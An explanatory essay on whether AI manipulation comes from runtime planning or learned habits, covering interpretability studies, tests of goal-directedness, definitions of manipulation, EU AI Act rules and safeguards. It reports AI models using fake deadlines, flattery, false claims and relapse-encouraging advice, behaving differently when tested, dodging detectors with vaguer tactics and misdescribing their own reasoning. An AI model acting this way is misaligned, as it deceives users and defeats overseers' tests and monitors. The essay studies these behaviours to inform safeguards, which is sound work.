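The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's researchers found internal features (patterns of activity that represent a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they injected the feature for another word in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. However, they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

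Reading a future word from a network's activity is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. They require two kinds of causal evidence. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it.

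Hanna and Ameisen tested this on models from the Qwen-3 family with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate the word "accountant" to continue correctly with "an". The 14-billion-parameter model usually did, and suppressing its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an". It planned much less over a whole line of verse. When the researchers altered the rhyme features of the larger models, about 40% of lines ended in the new rhyme, but the words before it were hardly any better suited to it.

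*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that information a probe can decode may have little causal effect. In the largest models of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break. Replacing this activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Both models are larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size alone can't explain the difference. *What's the plan?* (2026) similarly reports that, among smaller models, steering at the line break was effective in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B.

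Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find it. Replacing all the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Anthropic result applies, not as a refutation.

The negative results offer limited reassurance about current systems, because the models tested are far less capable than today's leading ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with size. They also suggest that reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan. In ordinary pretraining, the model always receives the correct next word, so it never has to continue from its own poor choices. In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from what it wrote, so a model trained to persuade over whole conversations can fail because of a clumsy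 opening.

None of these studies shows planned manipulation. A model that plans a rhyme only has to anticipate its own words, while a model that plans to persuade someone has to predict how that person would react and choose its words because of that prediction.

### Does written reasoning reveal a plan?

Written reasoning lets a model do a search that might not fit into a single pass. But it can also justify a reply that training had already made likely, as in the distorted reasoning that Williams and colleagues found.

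Models can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A commenter on Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* compared made-up reasoning to planning a rhyme, because the model settles on an answer and then works out steps that lead to it. If so, the model is planning the justification, but that doesn't mean it planned the answer.

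An experimenter can test whether the reasoning affects the model's choice by editing it. Suppose the alarm seller's reasoning predicts that a deadline will make an anxious customer buy. The experimenter can change it to say that the deadline will drive the customer away, then let the model finish. If the model now sends the evidence, the written prediction affected its choice. If it still sends the urgent message, the reasoning was probably only a justification. The experimenter should also test the model with the reasoning removed entirely. If it sends the urgent message 90% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it, the model has a habit that the reasoning barely changes.

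This test can show that the text affects the reply, but a model might follow an edited prediction merely to stay consistent with what it seems to have written. The test also can't detect planning that never appears in the text.

### Changing what counts as success

Psychologists use a test called *outcome devaluation* to separate habits from goal-directed actions in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unpleasant, for example by giving it to the rat away from the lever and making the rat ill afterwards. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, so that the rat can't learn from new results. A rat that pressed the lever to get the food should immediately press it less, while a rat acting from habit keeps pressing.

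For the alarm seller, let $v$ be the value of a sale. A planner chooses

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \; v \cdot P(\text{sale} \mid a, x)$$

Normally $v = 1$. Suppose the experimenter tells the system that the alarms have a dangerous fault, so every sale does harm and $v = -1$. If it can still send only the two usual messages, a planner switches to sending evidence to anxious customers and urgency to sceptics, and its sales rate falls from 50% to 20%. A fixed policy $\pi_\theta(x)$ doesn't contain $v$, so it keeps selling to 50% of customers until someone retrains it.

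A model that follows instructions can pass this test without any search. The announcement about the fault becomes part of its input $x$, and its training probably included many product warnings. It may have learned one habit for selling alarms and another for discouraging people from buying dangerous ones. Passing shows that the model's behaviour depends on the stated goal, but not that it compared the likely results of different messages.

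A planner may also keep searching for persuasive messages after learning that sales do harm, if training gave it the objective of making customers say yes. From the outside, the planner would then look like a system with a fixed habit.

A more demanding version changes the value of a sale by degrees. Suppose the experimenter tells the system both messages' sales rates with anxious customers, and adds that a fraction $\rho$ of those who buy after the urgent message return the alarm, which makes the sale worthless. The urgent message is now better only if

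$$0.6\,(1 - \rho) > 0.3$$

so a planner should switch to the evidence once returns exceed 50%. If the experimenter raises the evidence-based message's sales rate to 45%, the switching point should move to 25%. A habit of avoiding urgency whenever someone mentions returns would not produce this pattern. A network could still have learned to turn such figures directly into choices, so even this result wouldn't prove that it searches.

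### Unfamiliar listeners and limits on reasoning

Another test keeps the goal the same but changes what the person believes. Suppose a customer sounds worried, and the system learns that she believes all sellers hide their product's worst defect. A planner could work out that admitting a defect might earn her trust. A policy that learned to answer worried phrasing with an invented deadline would still send the deadline.

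The experimenter should describe what the customer believes, because a planner with a wrong model of the customer would fail too. The description shouldn't say which message would work, or the system could succeed just by following instructions. Only the first message should count, because a trained policy can also adapt after seeing replies. In a similar MindGames condition, o3 could see its target's preferences and did much better than when it had to discover them. Success would show that the system can use a new description of a person, but it wouldn't rule out a general skill learned from the many descriptions of people in its training text.

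Experimenters could also repeat the devaluation test with no written reasoning, with a short limit on it and with a long one, using meaningless filler of the same length as a control. They should measure which message the model chooses rather than how many people it persuades, because longer reasoning might also make the model more persuasive by helping it recall more facts. If the model changes its message only when it can reason, the planning probably happens in the written reasoning. If it changes its message even without reasoning, it could be relying on another habit, or it could be looking ahead inside the network, as Leela does.

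### Intervening on predicted reactions

The most direct test would be to look for an internal prediction of the customer's reaction and alter it. Researchers could train a probe to read from the network's activity whether a customer is likely to buy after a particular message. While the model is choosing what to write, they could lower the predicted success of the urgent message and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then sent the evidence instead, that would strongly suggest planning, especially if raising the prediction again restored the urgent message.

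The difficult part is separating a prediction of the customer's reaction from a description of the customer. A learned persuader may send the urgent message because it represents the customer as anxious. Changing "anxious" to "sceptical" inside the network would also change its message, even though it had not predicted any reaction. The intervention therefore has to change the expected effect of one message while keeping the network's representation of the customer the same. It also needs controls, such as random changes of the same size, which Jacopin used in the rhyme experiments.

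A negative result would be harder to interpret. The probe might have missed the prediction, or another part of the network might have overridden it, as happened in the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied.

### Combining the tests

Because each test has a different weakness, the pattern of results across several tests is more informative than any one of them:

| Does the system change its message when a sale becomes bad? | Further test | What the result suggests |
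|---|---|---|
| Only when it can write out reasoning | Reverse the predictions in its reasoning | If the message follows the edit, the written reasoning is part of the planning |
| Even without written reasoning | Alter its internal prediction of the customer's reaction | If the message changes, the network plans internally; if not, a learned response to instructions is more likely |
| Never | Describe an unfamiliar customer | If the system adapts its sales message, it may be a planner with a different goal; if not, a fixed habit is more likely |

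The last row matters most for safety because a planner that ignores the developers' new goal is easy to mistake for a harmless habit. It would keep trying to sell the faulty alarms, but it would find new ways to do so with new kinds of customers.

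## Does the absence of a plan change responsibility, law or safeguards?

A made-up deadline misleads an anxious customer whether the model planned the deception at runtime or learned the behavior in training. Tests that could distinguish the two cases are difficult, and a court or regulator will rarely have enough access to run them. Yet many definitions of manipulation depend on the manipulator's intent. Under those definitions, behavior learned in training might not count as manipulation because the model intended nothing, and its developers might therefore avoid blame.

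### Intent, effect and incentive

Carroll and colleagues compare definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The alarm-selling policy lacks only intent, because it doesn't plan. It had an incentive, because the fake deadline earned reward in training. Its influence is covert, because the customer doesn't know the deadline is fake, and harmful if she buys an alarm she didn't need.

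Some philosophers treat intent as essential. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The learned persuader doesn't manipulate anyone by this definition. Baron requires only that a manipulator intend some result and be reckless about how to get it, not that they intend to manipulate. The learned persuader doesn't meet this definition either, though the company that trained it might.

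Another approach defines manipulation by its effect on the person. In Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson imagine an Instagram algorithm that learns to show people far-right videos next to advertisements for guns. Both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching, and the engineer expected none of this. The algorithm seems to manipulate people by bypassing their judgment, although nobody intended it to.

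But a definition based only on effects covers too much. Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with, and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger's face has bypassed his judgment without manipulating him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add a condition that the behaviour must exist partly *because* it tends to influence people in this way. The algorithm shows the videos because they keep people watching, whereas the stranger's face doesn't look as it does because of its effect on Daniel.

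This condition also helps with a problem that Carroll and colleagues raise. A definition that leaves out intent seems to count a system as manipulative even if it tries a harmful message only once, by chance, while exploring. The alarm seller's first fake deadline was an accident like this, but by the thousandth, the policy was sending them because earlier ones had sold alarms.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, also replaces intention with function, but looks for something the manipulator lacks. In Klenk's view, influence is manipulative if it aims at a result and the aim of showing people reasons doesn't explain the choice of method. The accounts give different answers for the alarm seller:

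| Case | Requires intent | Effect on the person | Effect explains the behaviour | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner sends a fake deadline | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Trained policy sends a fake deadline | No | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Untrained policy sends one by chance | No | Manipulation | No | No |
| Trained policy sends honest test results because they sell | No | No | No | Manipulation |

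The last row is a problem for Klenk, who accepts a similar verdict about a politician who argues rationally only because rational arguments win votes. If that verdict is right, almost everything a sales-trained chatbot writes is manipulative, including its accurate price list. Klenk acknowledges the danger of classifying generative AI too broadly. The account by Pepp and colleagues seems more useful for deciding what to prohibit, because it distinguishes the fake deadline from the test results.

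Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation must be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably must, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes overt. A customer may recognize a deadline as a sales trick and still panic, which looks like neither persuasion nor coercion.

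### Can a system intend something without planning it?

"Intent" could also mean something other than a planning process. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal definition, under which an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other action just as good for the agent. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if Alice's car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the loss of the car was a side effect.

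Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative and $U$ the agent's utility. In simplified form, the agent intended the outcome $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi\big]$$

and $Y$ includes nothing unnecessary. For a planner facing anxious customers, the urgent message is worth 0.6 of a sale and the evidence 0.3. If every customer who would have bought after the urgent message were certain to buy after the evidence too, the evidence would be worth at least 0.6, so the planner intended the sales. If the urgent message also costs customers sleep, guaranteeing the lost sleep leaves the evidence at 0.3. The planner didn't intend that.

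This calculation requires the agent's own beliefs and goals, which are hard to find in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It just agreed when the user had already suggested a banana, but went on hinting when the user suggested an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana", not "apple".

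The test can be misleading. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that mentioning C-4 may have changed what GPT-4 understood about the text, or led it to give more weight to harmlessness. They prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions agree if an agent responds optimally to every such change and departs from its policy only for a strictly better result, but real language models meet these conditions approximately at best.

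As with outcome devaluation, a learned persuader can pass the behavioural test without planning. If it is told that the customer has already bought an alarm, it might stop selling simply because it learned the habit of stopping in such cases. By that test, it would have "intended" the sale even though it never compared any messages.

The result is clearer for the training process as a whole. If the company repeated the training with each sale guaranteed whichever message the policy sent, both messages would earn the same reward, and training would no longer favour the fake deadline. The training process therefore adapts in the way the definition requires, even if the finished network doesn't. If there is an intention behind the manipulation in this sense, that intention belongs to a process the company designed and ran.

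### Who is responsible?

Calling the algorithm the manipulator doesn't excuse the company. Pepp and colleagues argue that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing potential manipulators, whatever individual engineers intended. Carroll and colleagues also insist that describing an AI system as having intent doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility for safety. Baron's idea of recklessness fits well here, because a company that rewards sales in training wants a result and leaves the means to be determined by the training process.

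A company can argue that it couldn't have known what its model would learn in training. This excuse is sometimes reasonable, as when Chang and colleagues' model learned to argue for conspiracy theories from training on harmless arguments. But there are now several documented cases in which rewarding models for approval or success produced flattery or deception, so a developer who rewards thumbs-up ratings and doesn't test for flattery has a much weaker excuse.

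Responsibility may also fall on several companies, since one may supply the base model, another may choose the reward and a third may write the chatbot's instructions. For a model that learned to manipulate in training, the choice of reward seems to matter most because it determines which chance behaviors training reinforces. When a model instead plans manipulation, whoever sets its goal at runtime has comparable influence.

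Existing laws differ on whether intent matters. Carroll and colleagues note that US law requires intent for market manipulation in finance, while UK law doesn't. Most US laws against deceptive trade practices don't require intent either, but courts still treat proof of it as key evidence, and they have little precedent for finding intent in an algorithm. Personalization adds a practical problem, since a company whose chatbot says something different to every customer may be unable to monitor all the conversations or reproduce them later.

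### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act deals with manipulation directly. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
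- People therefore make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), the word "purposefully" does not limit the prohibition to manipulation that a human intended. The prohibition also covers systems that learned to manipulate people from examples or by gaming human feedback. For learning from examples, the guidelines cite the paper by Carroll and colleagues. The prohibition can apply because of the company's objective, an objective implicit in the system, or the system's effect alone. One example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous exercise, though its provider meant it to promote healthy habits.

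Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that encouraged vulnerable users to relapse. If a company released that chatbot, the case would closely resemble this example. The alarm seller would probably fall outside Article 5, because buying an unnecessary alarm is a modest loss. It could still break consumer law, because under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a misleading practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision.

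A standard based on the average person could miss targeted manipulation, since the average user of that therapy chatbot got good advice. When manipulation is highly personalized or harms specific vulnerable groups, the European Commission allows authorities to assess its effect on particular individuals instead.

Article 5 doesn't require intent, but authorities should consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable precautions. "Merely incidental" manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken such precautions. The guidelines don't define "incidental" precisely. A fake deadline that a model produces once by chance seems incidental, whereas one that became more common during training because it sold alarms does not.

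A company that breaks the prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission says authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a court could read "purposefully" more strictly.

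### Measuring attempts and measuring effects

A law based on effects needs a way to measure them. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, then discussed it for at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group read one-sided information cards instead.

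The researchers measured manipulation in two ways. *Propensity* is how often the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and false urgency. Another language model counted these replies, but only in the public policy conversations. *Efficacy* is how often people strengthened or reversed their opinion, agreed to a step such as signing a petition, or committed part of their bonus payment.

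With explicit instructions to manipulate, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue. With only the goal, 8.8% did. This large difference in attempts had little effect on results:

| Topic | AI compared with information cards | Instructions to manipulate compared with the goal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More opinions strengthened and reversed, and more petitions signed | No significant difference |
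| Investments | More opinions strengthened and reversed, and more money committed | More opinions strengthened |
| Supplements | More opinions reversed, but only with instructions to manipulate; fewer strengthened with the goal alone | More opinions reversed |

People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned some group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, uncorrected for the number of comparisons, so they don't show which of these cues change minds. For instance, the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade someone.

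Counting manipulative phrases therefore can't replace measuring effects. But the efficacy measure counts everyone who changed their mind, including those who heard a good argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call it *persuasive* efficacy. They also treat manipulation attempts as harmful even when they fail. A regulator needs both measurements, because efficacy alone could make a harmless but persuasive chatbot look worse than one that tries to frighten every user and fails.

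Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company can't assume that test results from one country will apply in another.

### Why a search for plans can miss manipulation

Some developers monitor the reasoning a model writes before it replies. A monitor might flag a sentence such as "this customer is anxious, so a deadline will work". Such monitoring could catch a planning persuader that writes down its plans, but a learned persuader has no such plan to write down. Even when the therapy chatbot wrote out its reasoning, it usually described its harmful advice as good for the user.

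Looking inside the network might not be enough to find a plan either. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may represent the world in terms unlike ours, so the people examining it might not recognize a plan to influence someone's mind.

Testing a chatbot's effects on people avoids these problems and doesn't depend on how the chatbot produced its words. An experimenter can randomly assign people to the chatbot or to neutral information, then compare their beliefs and choices. To separate manipulation from good advice, the experimenter can reveal the relevant facts afterwards, such as the lack of a deadline, and ask whether people stand by their decisions.

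Such a test needs the right participants, though. Suppose 30% of users would make some harmful choice anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 80% among the 2% who are vulnerable. The overall rate rises only from 30% to 31%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 7.84 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

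people. For the overall change this is about 33,000 per group, so the experiment would be more than six times as large as the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues combined. Among vulnerable users alone, about a dozen per group would be enough. Testers therefore have to recruit vulnerable people deliberately, which raises ethical problems, or examine records of real conversations.

A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. One that plans could work out that honesty will get it through the test, and one that learned manipulation in training could also have learned to change its behaviour when it detects signs of testing. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that suspends bad behaviour during evaluations and resumes it afterwards.

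### Telling a model to be accurate

A simple safeguard is to require true statements, whatever the process that produced them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI, which had instructions to argue either for it or against it. These are the average changes in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the three experiments with GPT-4o:

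| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, but the accuracy instruction removed roughly two-thirds of the model's power to promote conspiracy theories while hardly affecting its power to debunk them. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began presenting facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% of the standard model's. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for slightly more than half of the total reduction in the model's power to promote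 conspiracy theories, and failures to argue for them account for the rest.

Checking facts can't catch all manipulation, because a model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model instructed to be accurate raised belief by about 5 points. A model could deliberately search for misleading truths while planning, or it could learn in training to use them if they earned reward.

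An accuracy instruction also works only if the model follows it. Most of El and Zou's models became less truthful when trained to win over an audience, despite a similar instruction. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, nobody was rewarding the model for changing beliefs, so the results don't show whether a model would still follow an accuracy instruction after months of training on sales.

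The fourth experiment suggests that developers can build such a safeguard into the model. When allowed to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised participants' belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Corrections also helped in the GPT-4o experiments, where participants ended up believing the theory less than at the start if an AI rebutted the false claims immediately afterwards.

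### Remedies for habits and remedies for plans

Accuracy checks and corrections act on the words or on the listener, so they can work against both kinds of persuader. Other remedies depend on where the manipulation comes from:

| Remedy | Learned persuader | Planning persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rewarding sales or approval | Removes the pressure, though old habits can last until retraining | Works only if it changes the goal the system plans for |
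| Remove manipulative examples from the training data | Prevents copying, but not discovery by trial and error | Leaves the system able to work out the tactics for itself |
| Remove the simulated listener or the scoring of replies | No effect | Weakens or stops the planning |
| Monitor the written reasoning | Finds little | Finds the plans that the system writes down |

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways to change the incentive. Developers can remove it, for example by heavily penalizing influence on users or by limiting what the system can do to them. They can also hide it by optimizing the system as if its outputs had no effect on some part of the user's state, such as mood. A policy trained this way gains nothing from making customers anxious, because the training calculation treats their mood as unaffected by the policy's outputs.

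Penalizing all influence would make many useful systems worthless, since a tutor has to change what students believe. Penalizing a particular tactic is more practical but easier to get around. Suppose the alarm company detects half of all fake deadlines and deducts 0.7 of a sale for each one it catches. The urgent message is now worth $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.25$ with anxious customers, less than the 0.30 for the evidence, so training favours the evidence. But if a vaguer message ("these are going fast") sells just as well and the company catches it only 10% of the time, it is worth 0.53. A planner that knows the detection rates would switch to the vaguer message immediately, while a learned persuader would switch only if it happened to try that message in training.

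Data filters face the same difficulty, as Williams and colleagues found when their model learned subtler manipulation.

Shortening the period over which a system earns reward removes some opportunities for manipulation, since a recommender can't addict someone with a single video. But short-term feedback can favour flattery, as it apparently did with GPT-4o. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a company may still select for long-term manipulation if it repeatedly retrains and adjusts a short-sighted system and keeps whichever version is most profitable.

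A restriction on runtime planning has an even simpler loophole, because a company can train an ordinary policy on a planner's best replies. The released system would comply with the restriction and still use many of the same tactics. Rules on planning would therefore have to cover training too.

### Is a system without planning safe?

The case for saying yes extends Millidge's argument that amortized systems are more predictable. A learned persuader tends to repeat the tactics it learned in training, so testers who find a tactic can look for it everywhere and train it away. The persuader can't invent a new approach mid-conversation when a customer recognizes the old one. A safeguard should therefore last longer against a learned persuader than against a planner, as the vaguer sales message illustrates.

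But predictable behaviour helps only if somebody tests for it, and OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's flattery. A human con artist has to plan each fraud, but a chatbot's habit repeats without planning, so even a rare habit can do a lot of damage on a service with 500 million weekly users. If each user had one conversation a week and the habit caused serious harm in one conversation out of 10,000, it would harm 50,000 people a week.

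The claim also assumes that developers know their system doesn't plan. Nobody can yet establish this reliably for a large language model. Even if developers are right about one version, the model may start to plan after more training or when they let it reason for longer, and retraining can keep improving its tactics.
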